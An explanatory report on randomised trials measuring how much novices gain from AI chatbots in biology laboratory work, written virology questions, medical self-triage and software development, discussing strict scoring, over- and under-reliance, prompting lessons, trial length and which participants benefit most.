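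Strict marking also makes the gap in scores look larger than the difference in understanding. On the molecular biology test, an answer earns credit only if it identifies all the correct statements and no others. Suppose each question has seven statements and errors on them are independent. Someone who judges 90% of the statements correctly would get 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the questions right, while someone who judges 82% correctly would get 0.82⁷, or 25%. Those results are close to the scores of the best model and the assisted novices, so a difference of eight percentage points in accuracy on individual statements could halve the score.

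### Members of the public using chatbots for medical decisions

Medical researchers had seen the problem before. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well alone.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested people without medical training on a much larger scale. They collected data from 1,298 UK residents between August and October 2024, released a preprint in April 2025 and published the study in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they chose one of five courses of action, from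 self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they considered relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

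The control group chose the right action about as often as the AI groups. It identified the right condition more often than they did, 47% of the time according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. AI assistance helped less here than in the biology trial, where novices scored below the models but still gained a great deal from them. The medical scenarios described common conditions that many people could recognise or look up, so the control group had less need of a chatbot.

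The 60-point shortfall on conditions somewhat overstates the problem. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses weren't penalized, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Long lists gave no advantage on the choice of action, where the average shortfall was about 12 points.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a relevant condition came up at any point in each conversation, which shows where the information was lost.

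| | Relevant condition named by the model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation | Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Control group | – | – | 0.55 to 0.67 |

On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario and 68.6% of the time in conversation with people, whose final answers included one at most 34.5% of the time. Command R+ did worst alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, and its users then named one least often. The conversation figures have margins of error of about 6 points, so that ranking is uncertain, but the models' solo scores were not a useful guide to how well their users did.

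All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether their users would benefit. A later Chinese trial could help answer this. It enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025, according to AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. The plan was to compare people using the DeepSeek chatbot with people using a search engine and with the model alone, according to Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*.

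### Incomplete questions

A model can't use information that the user leaves out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user began with only part of the relevant information. In 7 of the 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One user with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

In another case, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only the second said that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as the model responding inconsistently to similar messages, but the detail the first person left out may explain the difference just as well.

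When patients leave out important facts, doctors can ask about them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient says and the tidy case descriptions on which developers test models. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors could reach the finally accepted diagnosis in 66 cases from the referral letter and the patient's own account. A model that relies on the user to volunteer the important facts will miss some that a doctor would have asked about.

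Informal wording seems to be less of a problem than missing facts, at least for newer models. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports a test of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on judging how urgently patients needed care. The models were right 63.6% of the time in an exam format and 70.1% when given messages worded as a patient might write them. But researchers wrote these messages, so the test can't show what real patients would have left out.

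Bean and colleagues also replaced their participants with a language model that played the patient. They told it to use lay language, keep its messages short and consult one of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human participants but far below the 94.9% for models that had the full scenario. Much can therefore be lost in a short conversation even when the "user" reads and writes without difficulty. However, the simulated patients' scores for naming conditions were unrelated to the human participants' scores across the scenarios, so the simulation is a poor guide to where real people go wrong.

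Incomplete questions probably explain less of the shortfall in the biology trial. Participants there could paste the full text of each problem into a chatbot, and most asked a model directly for the answer at some point. But people don't always start by giving the model the whole question, even when they can. One participant mainly had the model write out or explain a procedure, compared this with the answer choices, and asked the model to double-check the answers. A model may respond differently when checking a novice's answers than when given the original question.

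This cause should matter more in physical laboratory work than in either of these studies, because people at a bench have no written problem to paste into the model.

### Correct answers overlooked

In Bean and colleagues' trial, a relevant condition came up in 68.6% of conversations but appeared in at most 34.5% of final answers. Participants therefore left out the relevant condition in at least about half of the conversations that mentioned one. The totals don't show whether they didn't notice it, didn't believe it, or thought it wasn't worth listing.

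The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct, which made it difficult for participants to choose the right ones. Of the conditions that participants went on to list, 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

Some knowledge of the subject may help people recognise a good answer. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 students, nearly all of whom had used language models before. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a disease that inflames the blood vessels, 85.3% of the AI group and none of the control group were right. These students could probably judge whether a suggested disease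 fitted the patient, which most members of the public could not. But medical knowledge is only one possible reason for the better result, because the students also worked on different cases with a different model, and the physicians in the earlier trial knew far more medicine yet gained little.

### Wrong answers accepted

Novices often can't tell when a model is wrong. In the biology trial, participants with AI who reported being 100% confident averaged about 45% accuracy. They judged their own answers better than the control group, which averaged about 35% at the same confidence. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

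But accepting wrong answers doesn't by itself put anyone below the model. A participant who copied every answer from a model, right or wrong, would get the same score as that model. Believing the model too readily can only produce a shortfall in combination with something else:

- The participant asks a poor question, so the model gives a worse answer than it gave in the solo test.
- The participant relies on a weaker model than the one used for comparison.
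- The model offers several answers and the participant picks a wrong one.

The third clearly happened in the medical trial, where a typical conversation contained about twice as many wrong conditions as right ones. Models also sometimes got worse as the conversation went on, which would not show up in a test where each question is asked once. In two of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the model began with correct suggestions and added incorrect ones after the user gave more details.

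### Too little reliance

People can also do worse than the model by overruling it when it is right. This can lower scores a lot under strict marking, because changing a single statement turns a fully correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose a model gets 49% of the questions right, and a novice changes half of its answers regardless of whether they are correct. If the changes hardly ever fix a wrong answer, the score falls to about 25%, which is what assisted novices got on the molecular biology test. This example only illustrates how large the effect could be, because the trial did not count how often people changed a model's answer.

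Zhang and colleagues believe that novices scored below the models partly because they relied on them too little, and report that novices who deferred more did better. This finding supports their view but doesn't prove it, because people may defer more readily on questions where several models agree, which are the questions models are most likely to get right. In that case, deferring more on the remaining questions would help much less.

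The medical trial provides a little direct evidence of distrust. One participant seems to have withheld information to test the model's suggestions against it later. This check is sensible, but it also gives the model less information. Bean and colleagues suggest that even occasional mistakes could lead users to disregard a model's advice, including correct advice.

The remedies for too much and too little reliance conflict. Telling novices to trust the model more would have raised their scores on questions where it was usually right, but would lower them wherever it is usually wrong. Novices need a way to tell which questions the model is likely to get right, and for a beginner that may be nearly as hard as answering them.

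### Tasks that need hands as well as answers

In physical work, a person can receive correct instructions, believe them and still fail to carry them out. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 31% of the AI group never managed to grow cells, even though the models gave usable instructions for it.

Suppose a chatbot's instructions for building a radio are right 90% of the time, and a beginner can follow right instructions 40% of the time. If wrong instructions always lead to failure, 36% of beginners will build a working radio. A perfect chatbot would raise this only to 40%. The same improvement would raise the chatbot's score on a written test of radio building from 90% to 100%, but the test would not show that most beginners still fail to build a working radio.

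The 90% is the share of instructions that were right, and the 36% is the share of beginners with a working radio, so these beginners should not be described as scoring 54 points below the model. The chatbot cannot build a radio at all. Comparing assisted people with the model alone makes sense only when both can attempt the whole task, as with the written questions in the biology trial.

### Why the model's solo score is not a ceiling

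A person using a model can score higher than the model alone, because people sometimes know things the model doesn't or can check its answers against another source. Suppose a chatbot gets 60 of 100 questions about a radio right. A beginner with the radio in front of them gets only 25 right, but the chatbot gets 10 of those wrong. If the beginner always knew which answer to trust, the two together would get 70.

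Access to several models raises the limit further. In the earlier example of two models that are each right 70% of the time, someone who could always tell which one was right would score 91%, missing only the questions that both get wrong. Few novices could come close, but a very good user could score higher than the best single model.

In some studies, people have done better than the AI they were using. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) compared people using an AI assistant with the assistant alone. The assistant looked up passages in documents before answering, and the people could also read the source document. The people outperformed the assistant at all three model sizes tested, from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. They preferred to use the assistant and the document together for about a quarter of the questions, which suggests that they did better partly by checking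 against the source.

In preliminary results from *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), 42 people corrected the numerical predictions of a model that was weak on some kinds of case. Their average error was 99, compared with 121 for the model alone. In both studies, people were able to correct for the AI's weaknesses. A novice checking a leading model's answer about virology is less likely to be able to do so, although one participant in the biology trial noticed that Claude and Gemini gave contradictory answers about a laboratory step and looked it up. Participants in the medical trial also sometimes corrected the AI. One user steered Llama 3 away from its first misreading of the symptoms and reached the right conclusion.

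The solo score also depends on how researchers ask the question. The five models in the triage test gained more than six percentage points when researchers removed the exam format. A solo score from a single zero-shot attempt may therefore be lower than the same model would get with better prompts, more attempts or web access. Refusals can also lower the solo score. Zhang and colleagues scored each refusal on the long virology exercise as zero, which reduced the models' average, so the assisted novices' lead over that average is weak evidence of how much the novices contributed.

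A model's solo score can also be too high a target for people who have to describe the problem themselves. The researchers gave the medical models a complete case that doctors had written, with the symptoms already selected and described. Participants could not have matched the models' 94.9% without passing on most of that description, which a person with real symptoms would not have.

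## Do prompting lessons and longer practice raise the benefit?

If novices lose much of a model's value by asking poor questions and misjudging the answers, researchers could teach them or give them more time to practise. There is little evidence that lessons work. The main biology trials either trained everyone or describe no training, and an experiment that randomised a prompting lesson among business consultants had a discouraging result. The evidence on longer practice is somewhat better, but extra hours can also help the control group.

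### The course in the laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues gave participants a four-hour course before random assignment so that everyone would have roughly the same familiarity with chatbots. The course wasn't built around one company's product. Participants worked at their own pace through exercises on sending images to a model, having it read documents, and guarding against hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). They also received written advice on prompts. The exercises used general scenarios, some close to biology, but no examples from the study itself.

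Participants took the course before the draw, so anyone who picked up a useful fact from the exercises was equally likely to end up with or without a chatbot. The timing also kept people who quit during the course from skewing the comparison, because they left before being assigned to a group. If only the AI group had taken the course, after the draw, people who found it tedious might have quit from that group alone. This trial counted dropouts as failures, so that would have made AI look less useful than it is.

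But with no untrained group for comparison, the trial cannot show what the course achieved. The paper's wording could mislead readers because it describes the AI group's treatment as access to "LLMs with LLM training and the internet" and the control group's as the internet alone, although both groups had taken the course. The trial therefore measured the uplift among people with a four-hour introduction to AI. Without the course, the uplift might have been smaller or much the same.

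The course may not have changed people's habits much. It included exercises on images, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers could count uploads only for OpenAI's and Google's models. Anyone who sent pictures only to Claude would be counted as sending none. The course also lasted only four hours, while participants could spend 156 hours in the laboratory.

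Hong and colleagues suspect that using AI effectively takes more prompting skill than participants started with or gained from the course, and they suggest stronger and more frequent training in future trials. That seems worth trying, but it may not fix the problems they observed. Someone who receives a wrong DNA sequence has to suspect the error, and a general prompting course may not help much with that.

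Teaching the control group about chatbots also has a drawback. People who spend four hours learning what a chatbot can do, and then find out that they can't have one, may be disappointed or tempted to cheat. Four of the 76 control participants admitted to occasionally using AI during the study. Excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions, and they might have used AI even without the course.

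### What goes wrong when only the AI group is trained

Suppose 20% of people in the radio trial succeed with the internet alone, and the chatbot truly adds 8 percentage points, which would bring the AI group to 28%. The organisers first give the AI group a prompting lesson that uses radios as its example, and one sample prompt happens to mention that a crystal radio needs a good connection to the ground. That fact is useful with or without a chatbot, and knowing it adds another 4 points. The AI group reaches 32%, so the organisers report an uplift of 12 points, although the chatbot added only 8.

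No statistical adjustment can remove the extra 4 points, because everyone who had the chatbot also had the lesson.

A lesson can have a similar effect without giving away any facts. It brings attention from the research team and may suggest to participants that the team expects them to do well, so they might try harder. The organisers could even out the attention by giving the control group an equally long lesson on searching the web, but this might also make that group better at searching. Comparing trained chatbot users with trained web users is reasonable, but the uplift would probably be smaller than with an untrained control group.

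Giving the same lesson to both groups solves the problem only if the lesson and the chatbot help people in separate ways. Suppose everyone in the AI group would have learned about the ground connection from the chatbot anyway. The lesson then raises the control group from 20% to 24% but leaves the AI group at 28%, and the measured uplift is 4 points instead of the true 8. So researchers who train everyone still need to keep the subject of the task out of the lesson, as Hong and colleagues tried to do.

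To find out what a lesson does, researchers would need to randomise the lesson as well as the chatbot, which gives four groups. Here is how the radio trial might turn out with a lesson that teaches both prompting and a little about radios:

| Success rate | No lesson | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 20% | 24% |
| Internet and chatbot | 28% | 38% |

The chatbot adds 8 points for people without the lesson and 14 points for people with it, so the lesson raised the chatbot's benefit by 6 points. The 4-point gain in the top row comes from knowledge or motivation, since those people had no chatbot to prompt. A trial that compared trained chatbot users with an untrained control group would report a gain of 18 points without separating these effects.

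A cheaper option is to train a random half of the AI group. In this example, that design would show a gain of 10 points, from 28% to 38%, but couldn't show that only 6 of those points came from using the chatbot better. If the lesson contained nothing about radios and didn't affect motivation, the whole gain would come from better use of the chatbot.

Even a trial that trains only half of its AI users needs many participants to detect a benefit. If Hong and colleagues had trained half of their 77 AI users, they would have compared 38 people with 39. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, so the margin of error on the difference between the two halves would have been around 21 percentage points. The trial would most likely have missed a 10-point gain, which would be impressive for a four-hour course.

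### A prompting lesson that may have backfired

The most relevant randomised evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants. The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of prompt engineering (how to word requests to a model). Some of the consultants worked on 18 realistic business tasks that suited GPT-4. On these, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without AI, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better.

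Other consultants got a problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. These consultants had to read interview comments and financial data and write a memo recommending what a company should do. According to MIT Sloan, those with GPT-4 scored 13 percentage points lower on the correctness of their recommendations than those without AI. Those who had also received the overview scored 24 points lower than those without AI, which is 11 points lower than those with GPT-4 alone.

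The lesson may not have done harm. The margin of error on that 11-point difference is about 12 points, if the consultants were spread evenly over the two sets of tasks and the three conditions, with about 126 people in each group. But the result would be unlikely if the lesson had helped people notice when the model was wrong.

Dell'Acqua explained the loss by saying that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI's recommendation. A prompting overview could make this worse by giving people more confidence in the tool, though the experiment can't show whether this happened. If it did, the effect of a lesson will depend on how often the model is right.

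Novices in biology probably have less to lose from trusting a model too much than the consultants did, since they would rarely have found the right answer by themselves. Suppose a novice working alone answers 20% of questions correctly, and a lesson makes them copy the model's answer on 80% of questions instead of 50%. On a subject where the model is right 60% of the time, their score rises from 40% to 52%. On a subject where it is right only 10% of the time, their score falls from 15% to 12%. A consultant who would have been right 80% of the time alone would fall much further in the second case, from 45% to 24%. (All of this assumes that people copy good and bad answers equally often.)

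So the consultants' loss is a reason to expect that a prompting lesson will raise some results and lower others, but not a good reason to expect it to harm novices overall. In the laboratory trial, more trust in the models might have helped with cell culture, where they gave usable instructions, and hurt with cloning, where they often didn't. A researcher who tested the course on only one of these tasks could reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

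#### Doctors and the prompting explanation

Medical researchers have also wondered whether poor prompting keeps people from getting the full benefit of a model. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that physicians in a trial by Goh and colleagues had median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh's team suggested that the physicians might have prompted the model ineffectively, stuck too closely to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The review notes that the trial didn't test these explanations.

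These failures also call for different lessons. A course in prompting could help a doctor who asks vague questions, but it would do little for one who reads the right diagnosis on the screen and rejects it. It would also do little for the members of the public who left a relevant condition out of their answer after the chatbot had mentioned it. Researchers could check the chat records to see which failure is more common before they decide what to teach.

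*From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial that responded to the same worry about doctors' prompting by changing the software instead of training the doctors. The researchers built a custom version of GPT-4 with a system prompt (a standing instruction that the user doesn't have to write) designed to help doctor and model reason through a case together. A system prompt is attractive for an uplift trial because participants can't forget or ignore it as easily as a lesson. However, the trial then measures the model together with the custom software, and people using the ordinary product may get less help.

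### What participants can learn in hours, days and weeks

A trial's length also determines how much its participants can teach themselves. The studies described so far range from a few hours to eight weeks:

| Time available to each person | Example | What there is time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 hours | OpenAI's written exercise | How to reword a question after a poor answer |
| Up to 2 days | Anthropic's planning trial | Some vocabulary, and which kinds of answer need checking |
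| Up to 156 hours over 8 weeks | The laboratory trial | Practical skills from videos and failed attempts, and which model is better at what |

Some trials are short partly for commercial reasons. Righetti writes in his post for METR that AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Developers released four new frontier models during the laboratory trial. A two-day trial fits the schedule, but it mostly tests the AI skills people already had. Righetti thinks many participants may be slow to learn to use a model well, and outside developers could take months to build tools and techniques that make it more useful. Even an eight-week trial may be too short to include these.

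The control group also learns during a longer trial, so the measured uplift will shrink over time if people with AI reach a given level sooner but the others eventually get there. The pipetting task in the laboratory trial roughly followed this pattern. Half of the AI group had succeeded after about 2 days and half of the control group after about 3, and successful participants needed a median of 5 attempts with AI and 8 without. By the end of the eight weeks, the success rates were only about 4 percentage points apart. Researchers who stopped after two or three days could have reported a substantial advantage that mostly disappeared later.

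Cell culture took much longer. Half of the AI group had succeeded by about day 31, and half of the control group by around day 45. If the trial had stopped after five weeks, it would have found that most of the AI group had succeeded while most of the control group had not. At the end, the AI group was still ahead by 13.6 percentage points. The final rates don't show whether the control group would have caught up if given another month, or whether the people who still hadn't succeeded needed help they couldn't get from the internet.

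Speed may matter in itself. A person who gives up after a month might never reach the point where the slower group catches up, and someone who works faster has more time for the next task. In the laboratory trial, the AI group's two-week lead in cell culture should have given it more time for virus production, the next step.

With harder tasks, a short trial can miss a real benefit because hardly anyone in either group finishes. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence in eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need to run longer. The step-by-step results suggest that the AI group was further along when the trial stopped. More time might have let more of that group finish, but it might equally have let the control group catch up. The results don't show which would have happened, and a three-month trial of the same tasks would be more informative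 than another eight-week one.

### Scores over time in the written trial

Zhang and colleagues had participants submit their best answer so far every half hour during each task and rate their confidence in it from 1 to 100. The researchers wanted to see when models helped most, when they stopped improving answers, and whether they ever made answers worse.

On most of the problem sets, scores in the AI condition rose over time while the control group's stayed largely flat, so the gap tended to widen, whereas with pipetting it narrowed. One likely reason is that pipetting gives clearer feedback. People practising with a pipette can tell from the measurements that an attempt failed and try something else. Someone answering a difficult virology question from web pages may not know whether another half hour of reading has brought them closer to the answer.

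These results also cast some doubt on the idea that novices without AI would catch up if they had more than 90 minutes, since extra time helped them little within the limits of the trial. Weeks of study could still make a difference, because a novice could then learn the underlying biology instead of searching for one answer.

The scores over time can mislead, though, because participants could stop once they had made no real progress since the previous checkpoint. If five of ten people score 60% and stop after half an hour, while the other five score 20% and carry on without improving, the average falls from 40% at the first checkpoint to 20% at the next, although nobody's answer has got worse. The average could also rise without any answer improving if mainly the stronger participants carried on. Researchers can avoid this by counting each person's last answer at every checkpoint after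 they stop.

On the long virology exercise, the AI group's performance declined slightly over time. The exercise consisted of up to two hours of reading followed by six separate parts, done in order, so later scores came from different questions. The two groups did equally well on the first part, the AI group did better on the fourth, and the control group did better on the second, third and fifth. The decline could mean that AI was less useful for some of the later parts, rather than that the model led people astray.

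More time on a question may also raise a participant's score because they can ask more questions, even if they haven't become better at using AI. Participants' notes do show signs of real learning. One person on the virology exercise got only generic suggestions at first, but found the model more useful after asking for exact details. Another, working on the human pathogen questions, felt that they were finding answers more than learning the underlying principles, so they might become very good at using chatbots without getting better at biology.

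The trial's ten participants without science backgrounds did about 40 tasks each over two months, while the 47 with technical backgrounds typically did only one. Zhang and colleagues report how scores changed during a task but not how the uplift changed between a person's first tasks and their last. That comparison would be worth making because participants always chose their next task from the problem set with the fewest completed, so the mix of subjects should have stayed fairly even over the two months. If the uplift grew, practice with AI would be a likely explanation, although the researchers would have to account for the biology participants learned along the way and the arrival of Claude Opus 4.

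### Practice can lower people's opinion of AI

Between the second and eighth weeks of the laboratory trial, the AI group lost faith in the models, while the control group became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped. Hong and colleagues attribute the AI group's loss of faith to the models' limits. Average ratings of mental demand somewhat support this explanation. They fell from 5.3 to 5.0 in the AI group and stayed at 5.2 in the control group.

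But the two surveys of participants' opinions came at different stages of the work. In the second week, participants had probably spent most of their time on pipetting and cell culture. By the eighth week, many had also struggled with cloning, where the models were weaker. The AI group's opinion could have fallen because the tasks changed, even if people were getting better at using the models.

The fall may even be a sign of learning. The models gave these participants a modest benefit at best, so anyone who started with high hopes and lowered them was judging the tool more accurately. Knowing when to distrust a model is part of AI proficiency, but it didn't lead to many more completed tasks, perhaps because a novice who stops trusting a chatbot about cloning still has to find the right sequence elsewhere.

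People who used the chatbots more heavily didn't succeed significantly more often at cell culture either. This doesn't show that practice is useless, because people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

### METR's trial with software developers

The best-known dispute about practice with AI tools concerns programming. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. Before the trial they had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated a 20% cut.

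Critics argued that many of the developers hadn't learned to use their tools. Nearly all of them had experience with chatbots, but fewer than half had used Cursor, the AI programming tool most of them worked with, before the trial. The one developer who had used Cursor for more than 50 hours did work faster with AI. This fits the critics' explanation, but one person is very weak evidence, and that developer may have used Cursor so much because it suited their kind of work.

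Another explanation is that these developers needed little help because they already knew their projects so well. Novices in a laboratory are in almost the opposite position, so we can learn little about biological uplift from the slowdown. The developers' mistaken impressions are more relevant. If professionals can misjudge AI's effect on their own work by this much, a novice's feeling that they have become good at using a chatbot is weak evidence that they have. To find out whether practice helps, researchers have to measure results, ideally after giving a random half of the participants several weeks with the tool before the trial.

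METR began a second trial later in 2025, with newer tools, but developers' greater practice with AI helped create a problem. Some no longer wanted to take part if it meant doing half of their tasks without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. AI probably saves the most time on those tasks, so leaving them out would make it look less useful. METR said in early 2026 that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year before, but that the trial couldn't reliably estimate how much. The trial also couldn't separate the benefit of practice from the benefit of better tools, since developers had gained both.

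Uplift trials may face the same difficulty. In 2025, Hong and colleagues found 153 people who would accept a 50% chance of working for eight weeks without a chatbot. But the people most used to learning with AI will be the least willing to accept that, and a trial without them can't measure how much their practice helps.

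## Which participants gain most, and do their habits of use explain it?

A trial's average result may not show how the effect of AI varies with participants' skill. Researchers can look for this variation using traits measured before the trial or behaviour recorded during it. Both groups include people with traits such as experience with chatbots, so researchers can compare experienced people who got the chatbot with equally experienced people who didn't. They can't do the same for habits of using the chatbot, because only the AI group used it. Researchers can't tell which control participants would have written 50 prompts a day, so they have no fair comparison for the people who did.

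The kind of skill researchers measure also matters. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) cites workplace studies in which people new to a field gained more from AI than experts did. RAND's cyber trial also found its largest gains among novices. These studies compared people by their knowledge of the task. There is much less evidence on whether people who are good at using AI gain more from it.

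### Measuring skill with AI before a trial

The easiest way to gauge people's skill with AI is to ask how often they use chatbots or how good they think they are at using them. But Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, cite earlier research in which how much people used AI did not directly predict how well they understood it, and people's ratings of their own prompting could be wrong. Li and colleagues also worried that asking about AI use at the start of a study could influence how participants behaved.

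Literacy tests measure what people know about AI. Potts and Sudhof mention several, including the GLAT test and a questionnaire that covers risks from misinformation to security. A score on a test with right and wrong answers is harder to inflate than a self-rating. But someone can know that chatbots make up facts and still not notice when one does.

Li and colleagues used a practical test to screen people they recruited online to play board-game puzzles with an AI assistant. Each applicant read a fictional scenario and wrote an instruction for an AI assistant. A panel of language models scored the instructions, and only people who got at least 3 out of 4 could continue. The panel's average scores agreed well with human scoring (a correlation of 0.83).

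This test is quick and would suit an uplift trial, but it measures only whether people can ask for what they want, not whether they can judge the reply, which is the other half of AI proficiency. Applicants taking it at home could also have a chatbot write the instruction. Because Li and colleagues used the test to exclude low scorers, their results can't show whether high scorers gain more from AI. An uplift trial could find out by testing all applicants before randomly assigning them to groups and admitting them whatever their score.

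A short practice task, done once with a chatbot and once without, would measure proficiency more directly than a questionnaire. Its topic would have to be unrelated to the main task, so that participants learned nothing useful for it. The practice task would take longer than a questionnaire, but a few hours is little in an eight-week trial.

### Did experienced users gain more in the laboratory trial?

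Hong and colleagues tested whether three traits changed AI's effect on success at cell culture. The table shows the factor by which AI's odds ratio changed with each additional standard deviation of a trait (a typical distance from the average). A value of 1 means the trait made no difference to AI's effect.

| Trait | Change in AI's odds ratio | 95% interval | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported experience with AI models | × 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 |
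| Experience in biology | × 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | × 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 |

None of these results is statistically significant. If anything, less experienced AI users gained more, which is unexpected. AI's overall odds ratio for cell culture was about 1.8. If that applies to someone with average experience, the estimate implies an odds ratio of about 3.2 for someone one standard deviation below the average and 1.0 for someone one standard deviation above. Chance is enough to explain this difference, so it would be a mistake to base a theory on it.

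Judging by the width of the interval, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI's odds ratio changed about 2.8-fold with each standard deviation of experience. With a difference that large, the odds ratio would have been about 5 for fairly experienced users and 0.65 for fairly inexperienced ones, so AI would have greatly helped the first group and hindered the second. The trial could easily have missed a smaller difference.

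A real difference is even harder to detect when researchers use experience as a proxy for proficiency. Suppose AI's odds ratio doubles with each standard deviation of true proficiency, but self-reported experience has a correlation of only 0.4 with proficiency. The odds ratio would then rise only about 1.3-fold with each standard deviation of experience, and researchers would need roughly six times as many participants to detect it.

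Hong and colleagues ran these tests only on cell culture because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. The models gave usable instructions for cell culture, so a plain question may have been enough to get them. Proficiency should matter more in cloning, where users had to catch wrong DNA sequences, but only 26 people in the whole trial succeeded at cloning, too few to split by experience.

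Participants filled in the baseline surveys in the fifth session, after random assignment, when the AI group had already had several days with the leading models. This could have changed how that group described its earlier experience. Only 127 of the 153 participants took the reasoning test, which came at the end. They averaged about 115 on a scale where the general population averages 100, so the trial provides little evidence about people with below-average scores.

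### Did heavy users do better?

Hong and colleagues also recorded how people used the chatbots. The AI group averaged 23 prompts a day, which would come to about 900 over the whole trial. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The low end includes two participants who withdrew within 48 hours without opening the tools. 40% of the group never uploaded an image.

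The earlier finding that heavier users did not succeed at cell culture significantly more often is uncertain. Each standard deviation of extra use per session went with 1.39 times the odds of success (interval 0.71 to 2.73). For someone with the group's average success rate of 69%, that much extra use would correspond to a rate of about 75% (interval 61% to 86%). The result for images was similarly uncertain (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52).

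Hong and colleagues say this argues against a simple dose-response relationship, in which more use brings more success. The data are too weak to support that conclusion, because they are compatible with heavy use being quite helpful. The researchers also didn't include this analysis in the plan they registered before they knew who was in which group. And the amount of text is a poor measure of skill, because one vague question can produce a very long answer.

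Even a precise result could mislead if people who struggle ask for more help. Suppose half of the 100 chatbot users in the radio trial find the work easy and half find it hard, and heavy use raises everyone's chance of success by 10 percentage points.

| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Find the work easy | 40 people, 60% succeed | 10 people, 70% succeed |
| Find the work hard | 10 people, 20% succeed | 40 people, 30% succeed |
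| All | 50 people, 52% succeed | 50 people, 38% succeed |

The trial randomly assigned who got the chatbot but not how much they used it, so a comparison of heavy and light users is not randomised. Heavy users succeed 14 points less often than light users, although heavy use helped every one of them. The comparison could equally overstate the benefit of heavy use if the most determined people both used the chatbot more and practised more at the bench.

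Comparing the heavy users with the whole control group doesn't solve this, since the control group includes people with every level of determination. Finding a habit that both groups share isn't enough either. Hong and colleagues checked whether AI's effect varied with the number of YouTube searches and found no significant difference. But having a chatbot can change how much people search, so those who searched YouTube a lot despite having one may differ from those who did so without one.

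### Checking answers and deferring to them

How people use a chatbot may matter more than how much they use it. Zhang and colleagues catalogued 28 features of what their participants wrote about the biology tasks. Twenty-one were yes-or-no labels, such as whether someone had asked a model for an explanation, and seven were numbers, such as the length of the text. According to the labels, 80.5% of participants with AI had asked a model for the answer to a question, 76.6% had asked for explanations and 61.0% had used a model to come up with ideas.

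The most encouraging figure is that 83.1% of participants mentioned trying to verify what a model had told them. This figure comes from their written notes, not their chats. One participant wrote that they had compared every numerical detail with the original database entry, but the figure doesn't show how thorough a check was or whether it found anything. One mention was enough to be counted, so participants who did around 20 tasks with AI had many more chances to be counted than those who did only one.

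Another difficulty is that notes written with AI averaged 92 words, compared with 41 for those written without it, and a longer note has more room for every kind of remark. Zhang and colleagues also think the notes written with AI often contained text from the chatbots. If a participant pasted in a chatbot's list of sources, the label might describe the chatbot's writing rather than the participant's research.

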